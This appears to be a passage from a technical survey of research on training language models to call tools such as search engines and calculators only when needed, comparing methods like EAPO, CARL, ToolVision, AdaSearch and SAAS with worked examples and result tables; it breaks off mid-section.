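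Tools matter much more when the answer isn't in the image. *Making Every Tool Call Count* tested an 8-billion-parameter model with and without its tools on 305 questions from HR-MMS, a test that usually requires a search. The model answered 4.3% correctly without tools and 33.4% with them. With tools, it corrected 94 wrong answers and got only 5 wrong that it had answered correctly without them. About 36% of the questions in Metis's reinforcement learning were of the search type, but the 13 benchmark results that Yan and colleagues report cover perception, documents, mathematics and logic. A search benchmark would be a much better test of whether Metis still calls tools when it needs them.

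In *Beacon*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how often four models, including Metis, called tools on easy and hard questions. Each model first attempted every question five times without tools. The researchers counted a question as easy if at least four answers were right and hard if at most one was, and left out the rest. The model then attempted each question another five times with tools allowed. The score averages the share of easy attempts made without a tool call and the share of hard attempts made with one, so a model that always or never calls tools scores 50%.

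Most of the four models averaged close to 50% or below across five benchmarks, and many strongly favoured either calling or answering directly. A score near 50% would mean that a model calls about as often on easy questions as on hard ones. If a tenth of the questions were hard, a model with a 2% call rate would score only 60% even if it made every call on a hard question. The finding may not apply to Metis, but together with the 2% call rate it makes it more likely that Metis has nearly abandoned tools than that it judges well when to use them.

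Ma and colleagues found that a flat incentive can change how often a model calls a tool without making it more selective. When they added 0.1 to the reward for correct answers that used the zoom tool, Qwen2.5-VL called it much more often, both on questions it could answer alone and on questions it couldn't. When they trained the same model without tools and then made the zoom tool available, it called the tool less on both kinds of question, which was the main reason its calls did less harm. A flat penalty on every call is the same incentive with its sign reversed, which is one reason to scale the penalty to how hard each question is for the model.

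## How can training penalise only the calls that were not needed?

To scale the penalty to difficulty, training needs a running estimate of how easily the model can solve each question. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces efficient agentic policy optimization (EAPO), which takes that estimate from the attempts that reinforcement learning already produces.

### Forcing some attempts to go without tools

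A model trained with tools rarely produces an attempt without one, so its training data contain little evidence about what it could have done alone. EAPO makes 16 attempts at each question and forces at least two of them to be tool-free. In those attempts the prompt forbids tools, and the program refuses to run any call the model writes anyway. The method then changes each attempt's reward in three steps:

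difficulty = 1 − (correct attempts ÷ 16)

efficiency = e^(−β × surplus calls)

new reward = (difficulty + (1 − difficulty) × efficiency) × original reward

Surplus calls are those beyond the fewest used by any correct attempt in the group, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty never applies to attempts that use no tools.

Suppose β is 0.5 and a correct attempt makes three surplus calls, so its efficiency is e^(−1.5), or 0.22. If the model solved the question in 12 of 16 attempts, the difficulty is 0.25 and the attempt keeps 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.22, or 0.42, of its reward. If the model solved it in only 2 of 16, the difficulty is 0.875 and the attempt keeps 0.90 of its reward. The same three calls reduce the reward six times as much on the easier question.

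If no tool-free attempt succeeds, the baseline is the fewest calls used in a successful attempt, so a necessary search is not penalised. But if even one tool-free attempt succeeds, every call counts as surplus. With only two forced attempts, whether this happens depends heavily on luck. A question the model can answer alone 30% of the time will produce at least one tool-free success in 51% of groups.

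This matters more because Chen and colleagues set β to 1 in their main experiments, so even one surplus call carries a large penalty. Suppose 14 attempts make one call each and 11 of them succeed, while one of the two attempts without a call succeeds. The difficulty is again 0.25, so a correct attempt with a call earns 0.53. Attempts with a call earn 0.41 on average, and those without earn 0.50. Training then discourages tool use, although the tool raised the success rate from 50% to 79%.

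### Fewer searches but as many calculations

Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on 10,000 examples, then compared EAPO with ordinary GRPO. The models could run Python and search Wikipedia. The table shows averages over five mathematics tests, including GSM8K, MATH and AIME, and over four sets of multi-fact questions, including HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Answers to the multi-fact questions are scored by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Tool calls per question are in brackets.

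| Model | Mathematics accuracy: GRPO → EAPO | Factual F1: GRPO → EAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.7% (1.13) → 55.0% (0.97) | 36.3 (2.54) → 42.9 (2.01) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2% (0.96) → 63.5% (0.99) | 46.8 (2.87) → 51.6 (2.08) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.3% (1.11) → 55.1% (0.99) | 48.7 (3.04) → 52.2 (2.11) |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the paper reports 7.27% better performance and 18.33% fewer calls. The performance gain is relative and amounts to about four points. The drop in calls comes entirely from the factual questions, because the model made slightly more calls in mathematics than before.

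Searches fell most on 2WikiMultihopQA, from 2.95 per question to 1.71, while F1 rose from 45.0 to 58.6. On MuSiQue, where the model can answer little unaided, searches fell from 3.10 to 2.46. A selective model would show this pattern. But Chen and colleagues also tested Reinforce++, another reinforcement learning algorithm, without any penalty for calls. It averaged 2.03 searches per question across the four datasets, about the same as EAPO, but had a lower F1 of 44.9.

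EAPO fails most clearly on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B got 90.2% of the problems right without tools. After EAPO it got 92.0% right but still made 1.01 calls per problem, compared with 1.08 after GRPO. The formula should discourage nearly all of those calls, so something must keep the penalty from affecting the model's decision to call. One possibility is that EAPO's update leaves out the text of each call, such as the search query or the code. If that text includes the marker that opens the call, the penalty can affect the decision only through the words around the call. The forced attempts might not help much either. If the prohibition on tools stays in the context when the model learns from them, they teach it to answer directly when told to, which it could already do.

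When the researchers removed the penalty and the difficulty estimate together, searches per HotpotQA question rose from 1.99 to 3.49 and F1 fell from 54.1 to 51.2. Calls on MATH barely changed, from 1.03 to 1.06. They didn't test a uniform penalty with the same attempts or compare their method with OTC-PO, so the results don't show that adjusting for difficulty is better than penalising every call equally. They also don't report call rates separately for questions the model could and couldn't answer alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests consist mostly of hard problems, and that measuring overuse would require a set ranging from easy to hard.

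### Giving each step its own credit

CARL, which Kumar and colleagues designed, puts no price on calls. It cuts each attempt into segments at the points where a tool changes the context:

1. In an invoke segment, the model reasons and writes a short program, which may contain a search. The segment ends when the code does, and the system runs it.
2. In an assimilate segment, the model reads the raw output and writes a summary of the relevant part. The system then deletes the raw output and keeps the summary.
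3. In the commit segment, the model writes its final answer.

An attempt with two calls has five segments, and a direct answer is a single commit segment. At every segment boundary, a critic estimates the chance that the attempt will end in a correct answer. A segment's advantage is the change in that estimate from the start of the segment to its end. For the last segment, the advantage is the reward, 1 or 0, minus the final estimate.

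In one of the paper's examples, the critic of the 3-billion-weight model started at 0.32 on a question that requires several facts. Suppose that a search raises the estimate to 0.60, a good summary raises it to 0.75, and the answer is correct (the last two estimates are invented). The advantages are

- invoke: 0.60 − 0.32 = +0.28
- assimilate: 0.75 − 0.60 = +0.15
- commit: 1 − 0.75 = +0.25

The credits add up to 0.68, which is 1 − 0.32, so the method redistributes credit without adding any. If the final answer had been wrong, the commit segment would have received −0.75 and the search would have kept its +0.28, whereas GRPO would have penalised both. In a real attempt, the model had to find out when a film's director was born. It found a passage with the name and the year but kept only the name in its summary. The search received +0.28 and the summary −0.22.

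All of this depends on the critic, a small network attached to the language model. Kumar and colleagues train it before reinforcement learning starts, on 32,000 attempts by the untrained model. About half of those attempts had to use a tool and the rest couldn't use one. Both halves included questions the model could sometimes answer alone and questions it never could. The critic learns to predict whether each attempt will end in a correct answer. For the 7-billion-weight model, preparing the data and training the critic took about 420 GPU-hours, slightly more than the reinforcement learning itself.

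After this warm-up, the critic's opening estimate separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.93 at 7 billion weights and 0.85 at 3 billion. Without a warm-up it was close to chance, at 0.54 and 0.51. The opening estimate is of the chance of success with tools available, not of the need for a tool. It separates the questions because most of those the model can't answer alone remain hard even with a search. If the search engine solved every hard question, the estimate would be high for both kinds and would no longer separate them.

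### How strong is the push to skip a search?

Suppose the critic starts with a 0.95 estimate that the model will answer a question correctly. A needless search leaves the estimate unchanged, so the invoke and assimilate segments earn about zero, while a correct direct answer earns +0.05. Kumar and colleagues argue that this pushes the model more strongly towards answering directly. But if the estimate is accurate, one direct answer in 20 is wrong and earns −0.95, so the average reward for answering directly is also zero (0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95).

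If the model calls with probability p, and is right with probability C after a call and D without one, an accurate critic's initial estimate is pC + (1 − p)D. On average, calling earns (1 − p)(C − D) and answering directly earns p(D − C). The gap is C − D, which also drives training with a reward for correct answers only. CARL measures this benefit with less noise, because a useful search is no longer penalised for a bad final answer. If a search lowers accuracy from 95% to 92%, the push to skip it is 0.03. If the search doesn't change accuracy, the push is zero, so CARL doesn't penalise harmless calls.

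So, apart from errors in the critic, CARL can teach a model to skip needless searches only to the extent that they hurt. They probably did hurt in these experiments. Kumar and colleagues forced their 7-billion-weight CARL model to use a tool on 200 questions that the untrained model could answer alone. It got 85.5% right when the search worked, 79.5% when the result was a passage about something else, and 78.0% when it was garbled text. Their search engine, a simple keyword matcher, often returned irrelevant passages. A better search engine would make needless searches less harmful, so CARL would train the model less strongly to skip them.

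The trained model made only 0.04 calculator calls per GSM8K problem, but training may not be the cause. The untrained model wrote less than half as much text on these problems when tools were optional as when they were required, so it was probably already skipping most calls.

### CARL's results on answerable questions

Kumar and colleagues compare against Search-R1, which they retrained on their own data with both GRPO and PPO. The table covers Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. As before, a question counts as answerable if the untrained model got it right at least once in five attempts without tools.

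| Method | Calls on questions beyond the model | Calls on answerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told to use tools every time | 100% | 100% | 72.4% |
| Search-R1 with GRPO | 96.2% | 87.5% | 75.1% |
| Search-R1 with PPO | 95.4% | 82.6% | 77.2% |
| CARL | 97.8% | 38.6% | 87.0% |

CARL's model was also 9.8 points more accurate on answerable questions than Search-R1 with PPO. With about 370 such questions, both this gap and the difference in call rates described earlier are convincing. During training, CARL's call rate on answerable questions rose to a peak and then settled near 39%, while Search-R1's kept climbing.

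The comparison holds under the stricter definitions of competence that Kumar and colleagues applied to the 3-billion-weight models. On questions that the untrained model got right five times out of five, CARL was 88.9% accurate and Search-R1 78.2%. CARL still got about one in nine of those questions wrong, though the untrained model must have answered some of them correctly by luck.

Kumar and colleagues kept FinQA and MuSiQue out of the training data. On FinQA, which needs a search followed by a calculation, the 7-billion-weight model scored 59.3%, against 56.2% for the untrained model when told to use tools. On MuSiQue it scored 30.4%, against 22.1% for Search-R1 with PPO. The gains were larger at 3 billion weights, from 38.4% to 46.6% on FinQA and from 12.1% to 21.1% on MuSiQue. These results show that the skill of searching and calculating carried over to unseen questions. They give little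 evidence about whether the model learned to skip unneeded calls, because the untrained model could answer fewer than one in ten of these questions without tools. On MuSiQue the 7-billion-weight model made 3.28 calls per question, close to the 3.48 of Search-R1.

The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B from scratch with the same procedure. It averaged 31.9% on the three search tests, against 23.6% for the better Search-R1 version. They don't report how often it called on answerable questions.

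### What CARL's gains depend on

CARL and Search-R1 differ in more than how they assign credit. CARL replaces the raw search results with a summary, whereas Search-R1 leaves them in the context. CARL also has a different critic and calls its tools through Python. Kumar and colleagues say that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the credit, and they ran several controls with the 3-billion-weight model. Each row changes one part of CARL, and the score is the average accuracy over five tests and three training runs.

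| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| CARL | 48.0% |
| One shared credit for each search and its summary | 46.0% |
| Same number of cuts, placed at line breaks | 43.6% |
| Same number of cuts, placed at random | 42.2% |
| Each segment scored against the final result | 40.9% |
| Ordinary credit for each token | 40.4% |
| No warm-up for the critic | 39.8% |

In the fifth row, a segment's advantage is the final reward minus the estimate at its start. No segment of a successful attempt can then receive a negative advantage, so a wasted or botched search is credited too. The version in the sixth row keeps CARL's summaries and tools but uses PPO's usual credit assignment. It averaged 25.1% on the three search tests, almost the same as Search-R1's 24.8%, while CARL averaged 35.4%. The summaries and the Python interface therefore don't explain the accuracy gain by themselves, and the finer credit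 assignment probably does.

These controls measure accuracy, not call rates, so they don't show which part made the model search less on answerable questions. The warm-up may also affect how often the model searches. When the researchers raised the answerable share of the warm-up data from 35% to 75%, average accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. They suggest that too many easy questions lead the model to skip calls it needs. If so, part of CARL's selectivity comes from the mix of warm-up questions, which the developer chooses.

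### Asking another model whether the call was necessary

*Spurious Tool Use* gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, then subtracts 0.5 for each call that GPT-5 Nano judges unnecessary. The penalty was meant to discourage calls triggered by irrelevant cues. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, which usually need a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually need Python. In some training runs they attached an irrelevant tag, such as a fake web source, to every factual question. They then put the same tag on mathematics problems to see whether the model would search.

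Adding the fake source tag to GSM8K problems raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%. On DeepMath, a harder set, the tag raised it from 2.7% to 22.6%. Rewarding correct answers doesn't prevent these searches if they are harmless. In tests with a different tag, the effect largely disappeared when 70% or fewer of the tagged training questions were factual. The researchers found no such effect with tags associated with code, which they attribute to the model not improving on the mathematics problems during training.

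With the judge's penalty, the search rate on tagged problems fell to 0.2% on GSM8K and zero on DeepMath. Accuracy on the tagged GSM8K problems rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. The paper has only one 30-step training run per condition, but an effect of 39 points is too large to be noise.

The paper gives no search rates on factual questions after training with the penalty, so it doesn't show whether the model still searches when it needs to. A model that had stopped searching altogether would produce the same figures on mathematics. The researchers also didn't check how often the judge was right. If a tool raises accuracy from 30% to 70% and the judge wrongly calls it unnecessary, an attempt with the tool earns 0.20 on average after the 0.5 penalty, while a direct attempt earns 0.30, so the model learns to skip a call it badly needs. The tool would have to raise accuracy by more than 50 points for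 the model to keep using it despite the penalty.

The judge also gets only the question, the name of the tool and the input, with none of the earlier results. Its instructions count a call as necessary if the question requires that tool "at some point". Five identical searches on a question that needs one could therefore all pass.

### Comparing the same model with and without tools

*ToolVision*, whose fine-tuning examples came from a stronger model and a committee, measures need directly before reinforcement learning begins. The fine-tuned model, which has 8 billion weights and answers questions about images, makes 16 attempts at each question without tools. If at most eight are correct, it makes eight more attempts in which tools are optional. The results decide how much extra reward a correct, error-free attempt with a tool will earn:

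| Result of the test | Bonus | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| At most 8 of 16 right without tools; then at least two correct attempts with a tool and at most one without | 0.5 | 8,460 |
| At most 8 of 16 right without tools; then exactly one correct attempt with a tool | 0.2 | 6,481 |
| 9 to 15 of 16 right without tools | 0 | 9,980 |

The researchers leave out questions that the model always solves and hard questions on which tools show no clear benefit. They also add a penalty of 0.05 for each call after the sixth. This penalty applied to only 0.15% of attempts.

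This method rewards useful calls instead of penalising needless ones. The researchers chose a bonus because their model's calls fell to zero when training rewarded only correct answers. With a flat bonus of 0.2 on every question, the model kept calling tools but scored worse than with the measured bonuses on all nine tests. On V*, for example, it scored 77.0% with the flat bonus and 85.9% with the measured ones. The flat bonus was also smaller than the measured ones on the questions that most needed a tool, so the comparison changes the size of the bonus as well as its target.

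The test of need can reward tool calls that add nothing. Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time with or without a tool, and always uses a tool when it has one. It will probably get at most eight of the 16 tool-free attempts right, which passes the first stage. In the second stage every attempt uses a tool, so none can be correct without one, and there is an 89% chance that at least two are correct with one. Overall, the question has a 77% chance of earning the largest bonus. Comparing the success rate with tools against the success rate in the 16 tool-free attempts would avoid this.

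The results show signs of overuse. The trained model called its text-reading tool on 84% of the questions in OCRBench, a test of reading text in images. The original model scored 81.9% there without the tool, so the trained model must have called the tool on many questions that the original already got right, at least about two-thirds of the test. A zero bonus gives the model no reason to stop making these calls if they do no harm.

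ToolVision also fixes its labels before reinforcement learning, so they can go out of date as the model improves. *AdaVDR*, the system for questions about videos, repeats its test with the current model at every training step. When the model can recover the information without the tool, the call gets half the usual credit. Adding this weight raised accuracy from 59.0% to 66.0% on one benchmark and from 52.0% to 55.2% on another. However, the model is still rewarded for calls it did not need. Over the course of reinforcement learning, it made fewer calls to locate things in the video and many more to read web pages, and its average number of turns on the first benchmark rose from 10.2 to 11.7.

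### What each signal gets wrong

The methods' rewards differ even on simple cases. The table applies each reward to three invented questions, assuming that an attempt with a tool makes one call. For EAPO, it uses the paper's penalty strength of 1 and two tool-free attempts in 16.

| Question | EAPO | CARL | Judge | ToolVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time with or without the tool | Strong push to skip | No push | Push to skip, if the judge sees the call as needless | No push |
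| Right 50% of the time alone, 80% with the tool | Push to skip in about three groups of attempts out of four | Push to call | Push to skip if the judge thinks a competent model could answer alone, otherwise push to call | Push to call |
| Always wrong, and the tool is irrelevant | No push | No push | Push to skip | No push, because the question is left out |

EAPO makes its worst mistake in the second row, where it can discourage a call that raises accuracy by 30 points. A smaller β would help. More tool-free attempts would also help, but they would leave fewer attempts in which the model practises with its tools. CARL handles that question correctly but does not favour either choice in the first row, where the call is unnecessary. Only the judge can penalise the call in the third row, because the other three methods learn from successful attempts and that row has none.

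A small penalty for each call, such as 0.05, would break CARL's tie in favour of the direct answer in the first row and keep most of the 30-point gain in the second. None of these studies combined a critic with such a penalty.

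## Is knowing when to search a different problem from knowing when to calculate?

The decision rule is the same for a calculator and a search engine, but the gain from a call is much easier to judge for a calculator. A hard multiplication looks hard, and the calculator always returns the right product. With search, "Who coaches PSG?" looks no harder than "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that the signal of need is weaker on factual questions.

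### Facts that change and pages that mislead

A model can be confident in an answer that used to be right. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) collected the dated histories of 1,342 facts, such as who heads a government or coaches a team. It marked a fact as changed if the answer at a model's training cutoff differed from the answer in April 2026. In six open models, the usual checks for a doubtful answer, such as low confidence or inconsistent attempts, spotted changed facts with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.56, which is close to chance. A probe trained to spot them reached 0.80 to 0.93.

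The models can't have learned about events after their training, so the probe has probably learned which facts tend to change. Even so, with enough searches to check 20% of the answers, it found 63% of the outdated ones, against 49% for a baseline built on how often such facts change.

Labels based on a model's own record can miss outdated facts, because the answer key can be out of date too. AdaSearch and SAAS, the two search methods described below, train on questions published in 2018 and 2019 and search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A model that gives the 2018 answer counts as not needing a search, even if the answer has since changed.

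A calculator gives a wrong result only if the model enters the wrong expression, but a search can return false text even for a perfect query. Lin, Chen and colleagues tested this by placing a harmful, misleading document at the top of the first search results. The attack succeeded on 91.7% of questions against Search-R1 and 76.7% against their own model, AdaSearch. Search-R1 searched on 97% of the questions and AdaSearch on 80%. If the attack worked only when a model searched, it succeeded on about 95% of the questions each model searched on, and AdaSearch was safer only because it searched less.

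### Questions with no answer to find

Every arithmetic problem in these tests has an answer, but many questions that people ask don't. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) at Apple and Duke University built a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones ask about the unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), assume something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out a detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). The researchers matched these with answerable questions of similar length and meaning.

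Nine models answered the questions with and without search. The right response to an unanswerable question was to abstain, for example by expressing uncertainty or asking for the missing detail.

| Kind of question | Answerable: correct, without → with search | Unanswerable: abstained, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 40.7% → 60.2% | 65.0% → 60.4% |
| False premise | 50.8% → 65.3% | 69.6% → 60.7% |
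| Missing detail | 73.8% → 80.6% | 27.7% → 22.0% |
| All | 55.5% → 68.8% | 54.7% → 47.7% |

One model accounts for most of the fall in abstention. Hermes3-3B abstained on 60.8% of the unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it. The other eight models' average abstention rate fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2 abstained slightly more often with search. The eight models' accuracy on answerable questions rose by about 13 points. For most of these models, search helped on answerable questions much more than it hurt on unanswerable ones.

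The harm may arise partly because few web pages explain that a question has no answer. Xie and colleagues found that evidence of this kind made up only 13% to 22% of the text that models retrieved for unanswerable questions. Models abstained at least about 90% of the time when all the retrieved evidence was of this kind, and less than 20% of the time when none was. The questions with only this kind of evidence may also have been easier to recognise as unanswerable. When the researchers added ten such documents per question to the search collection, abstention rose by only 3.6 points. Telling models in the prompt that they may abstain raised abstention by 10 points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5.

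To measure cost, they propose tokens per correctness:

(tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches) ÷ correct responses

Search doubled this cost, from 382 to 765. The 500 in the formula is based on a price of $5 per thousand searches and GPT-4o-mini's price of $0.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens, so the formula makes searching look too cheap.

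They also treat any rise in tokens per correct answer as a sign of over-searching, which is too strict. Suppose a model answers 100 questions from memory at 150 tokens each and gets 60 right, which is 250 tokens per correct answer. It then learns to search only on the 40 it would get wrong, using 1,000 tokens each, and gets 20 of those right. The average rises to about 610 tokens per correct answer, although the model never searched on a question it could answer alone.

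In another, more direct test, they took questions that a model got right, cut the attempt short after each search and made the model answer, to find the fewest searches that would have been enough. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. That is about 70% more than necessary, but only about one extra search for every four questions. The test may also overstate the waste, because it counts the remaining searches as unnecessary even when the model reached the answer early by a lucky guess.

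### Training the model to decide before it searches

Most training methods leave the decision to search mixed in with the rest of an attempt. Lin, Chen and colleagues made it a separate task in AdaSearch, which has two stages:

1. The model makes ten attempts at each question from memory and five with search. GRPO compares each group only with itself, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer.
2. The newly trained model attempts each question from memory again. If it is right at least half the time, the question's label is "yes" (its knowledge is enough), and otherwise "no". The model then learns to reason about what it knows and end with "yes" or "no", earning 1 if it matches the label.

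In use, the model makes this decision first. A program then gives it a fresh prompt, either to answer from memory or to search.

The table compares AdaSearch with Search-R1 and with a version that loses 0.05 of its reward for each search. It gives averages for Qwen2.5-3B over seven sets of factual questions. Easy questions are those the model gets right from memory. F1 is the score described earlier, with "search not needed" as the class to detect.

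| Training | Accuracy | Searches per question | Easy questions answered from memory | Answers from memory that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 1.64 | 0% | 39.0% | 0.1 |
| 0.05 off per search | 33.2% | 0.77 | 76.8% | 36.1% | 47.3 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 1.08 | 68.8% | 45.1% | 54.0 |

Search-R1 searched on almost every question. The model trained with the penalty searched too rarely, since nearly two-thirds of its answers from memory were wrong. AdaSearch falls between them, but more than half of its answers from memory were also wrong. Searching would not have corrected all of those answers, since Search-R1 got most questions wrong even though it almost always searched.

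AdaSearch loses about two points of accuracy and saves 0.56 searches per question. That trade is worthwhile only if avoiding a search is worth more than roughly 4% of the value of a correct answer. The estimate is rough because the accuracy figures weight the seven sets equally, while the search counts weight every question equally. The results for Llama-3.2-3B follow the same pattern, with accuracy of 40.7% for Search-R1, 36.2% with the penalty and 39.0% for AdaSearch.

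The stated reason is meant to show users why the model did or didn't search. AdaSearch's prompt asks the model to judge its own knowledge every time, but two judge models that read 500 attempts found an explicit judgement in only 44% to 48% of AdaSearch's, compared with about 7% of Search-R1's. The reasoning may not improve the choice much. A version trained to write only "yes" or "no" was a point more accurate than AdaSearch on Qwen, though 2.4 points less accurate on Llama.

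### Tracking a limit that moves

AdaSearch labels its questions once, after the first stage, while *SAAS* updates the labels throughout training. In one run, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

For each question, the current model makes one group of attempts with search disabled and another with it enabled. If at least two attempts without search are right, the question counts as not needing search. If none are right but at least one attempt with search is, the question counts as needing it. All other questions are undetermined. The rule is lenient, because with five attempts, a question that the model gets right 30% of the time without search would have a 47% chance of counting as not needing it. The penalties described earlier apply only to attempts with a fully correct answer.

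Penalising searches from the start can backfire, because a model that hasn't yet learned to search well gains little from searching. Even a small penalty can teach it to guess instead, and it then gets no practice at searching. When every search carried the same penalty, the model's searches fell sharply and training collapsed at around step 250. SAAS therefore rewards only the answer until accuracy stops improving, and then adds the penalties. After that, searches fell from about two per question to below one, while answer quality dipped slightly before holding steady.

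On Qwen2.5-3B, the full SAAS method averaged 45.8% accuracy with 1.13 searches per question. Without the first stage, accuracy was 40.9% with 0.95 searches. With labels taken from the original model and never updated, it was 42.8% with 1.07. AdaSearch's results also suggest that labels from the untrained model are poor, although a version of AdaSearch that updated its labels at every step did slightly worse than the two-stage one. Labelling once, late in training, may be enough.

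The next table compares SAAS with Search-R1 and HiPRAG, a method that rewards informative searches. It gives average accuracy on the same seven sets, with searches per question in brackets. A judge model scored the answers, so these figures aren't comparable with AdaSearch's.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.2% (1.47) | 42.9% (1.25) |
| HiPRAG | 43.6% (1.89) | 49.8% (2.19) |
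| SAAS | 45.8% (1.13) | 48.7% (0.97) |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, SAAS made fewer than half as many searches as HiPRAG and was about one point less accurate on average. The loss was larger on Natural Questions, where SAAS scored 47.8% and HiPRAG 56.0%. SAAS still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could answer from memory, compared with 82.8% for Search-R1 and 100% for HiPRAG.

### When to stop

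A calculator result usually settles the calculation, but after a useless search, a model has to decide whether to rephrase the query or give up. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that models make this decision badly even when they recognise that the results are useless.

The researchers gave seven models HotpotQA questions, a small search tool and eight actions per question. In some runs the tool failed, returning paragraphs about something else, and in others it recovered after one to three failures. After each result, the researchers asked the model whether the result was useful, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question couldn't affect what the model did next.

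The models judged a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven models stopped using the tool and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on only one of 284. When forced to answer at that point, it got 114 right from memory.

Prompts changed when the models stopped but rarely made them respond to the evidence. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that were given their budget mostly answered on the last action, and doubling the budget roughly doubled their calls without making them more successful. Telling models to answer after five useless results worked partly for two of the four open models. Search-R1, despite its training, was no more likely to stop after a longer run of failures. Only Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest model tested, partly adjusted to the evidence without help.

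Once a model had judged five results in a row useless, a program allowed it only to give a final answer. This raised average success by 2.6 to 9.7 points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. The failures were artificial, and a real source might recover after a sixth query, so five isn't a universal limit. Zhang and colleagues also note that answering from memory isn't always safe, because the memory may be out of date.

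### Searching when the model is probably right

All of these methods count a search as waste if the model would have answered correctly anyway. That is reasonable if only the final answer matters, but a search can also provide evidence for that answer.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions from memory and gets 90 right, then searches to check each one without changing any answers. The pages it finds support 81 of the right answers and one of the wrong ones. Accuracy is still 90%, so the searches would all look wasted if we scored only the final answers. But a user now has 82 supported answers, one of them wrong, and knows to check the other 18 more closely, half of which are wrong.

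*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) builds this kind of check into a system. A second agent with the same search tools tries to confirm a proposed answer and gives it a confidence score.

People also seem to value searched answers somewhat. In *Search Arena* (2025), users compared answers from models with and without web search. In a setting where users expected search, they preferred the answer from the model with search in 126 of 315 comparisons and the other answer in 90, with 99 ties. These votes measure preference, not accuracy.

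Freshness is a stronger argument for checking, because a model can't tell from its own confidence that a fact has changed. *LLMLagBench* (2025) gives the example of a model that bases its recommendations on outdated medical knowledge, and warns that models with search may not recognise that a question depends on the date. Uncertainty about the date also affects questions about the future. Xie and colleagues count a search for the winner of the 2030 World Cup as waste, while Lin, Chen and colleagues count searching as correct on questions nobody can answer. Searching for the winner is sensible if the model doesn't know today's date, since the tournament may have taken place after its training, but if the prompt says that it is 2026, a search can't find the answer.

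The decision rule can include these benefits. In the earlier example, a tool raised accuracy from 95% to 97% but carried a penalty of 0.05, so the model should have skipped it. If a source that the user can check is worth more than 0.03 of a correct answer, the model should search. That may be true for a question about drug doses but is unlikely for pub trivia. Xie and colleagues likewise accept that long searches can be justified in medicine and law. Rewarding a model for every search would be a poor way to encourage checking, because the model may write its answer first, as Dong and colleagues' vision model often did, and a later search can't correct it.

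## Does calling fewer tools cost accuracy?

A model can make fewer tool calls without getting more answers wrong if many of its original calls were useless. Otherwise, accuracy falls because most of the calls it drops were helping. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in how many useless calls their models made to begin with.

### Which results are reachable

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, a tool call raises the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 60% on 20 hard questions and from 60% to 70% on 20 questions of medium difficulty. On the other 60, which are easy, it lowers the chance from 95% to 90%.

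| Questions on which the model calls | Calls | Correct answers, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71 |
| The 20 hard ones | 20 | 81 |
| The hard and middling ones | 40 | 83 |
| Half of all questions, at random | 50 | 75.5 |
| All | 100 | 80 |

The accuracy-cost frontier is the highest accuracy a model can reach with each number of calls. Here it rises steeply to 81 correct answers at 20 calls, then slowly to 83 at 40, and falls with further calls. A model that calls the tool on every question is below the frontier, because it could make 80 fewer calls and get one more answer right. A model that calls only on the 40 questions where the tool helps is on the frontier, so cutting any of its calls lowers accuracy. Dropping the 20 least helpful calls loses two correct answers, which is worthwhile only if avoiding a call is worth more than a tenth of a correct answer.

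Training can also move the frontier. If the model learns to use the tool better and its accuracy on hard questions after a call rises from 60% to 70%, it gets 83 questions right with 20 calls. When a paper reports higher accuracy with fewer calls, the model may therefore have become more selective, more capable, or both.

*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) defines a Pareto-optimal point, the economists' term for a point on the frontier, as a pair of scores for accuracy and efficiency that no other policy beats on both at once. Taken literally, this definition could count a wasteful model as optimal. If needless calls did no harm, a model that called tools on all 100 questions would get 83 right, the same as the 40-call model, and it would count as optimal because the 40-call model beats it only on efficiency. The usual definition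 would exclude it, because it also rules out a point if another matches it on one measure and beats it on the other.

Cutting tool calls indiscriminately hurts accuracy because each saved call lowers it most where the model needs help. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, prompting Qwen3-4B to make fewer calls reduced accuracy 2.5 times as much per saved call on hard tasks as on easy ones. Telling Qwen3-14B to reason first about whether it needed a tool reduced the loss per saved call on easy tasks from 14.9 to 6.6. On hard tasks the loss was still 34.7, since the reasoning also led the model to skip calls it needed.

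### What each comparison held constant

A fair test of how selectivity affects accuracy requires training the same model twice on the same data, changing only the penalty for tool calls, and reporting both accuracy and the number of calls. Few studies do all of this. The table lists the main results from earlier sections, with tool use given as calls per question unless otherwise noted.

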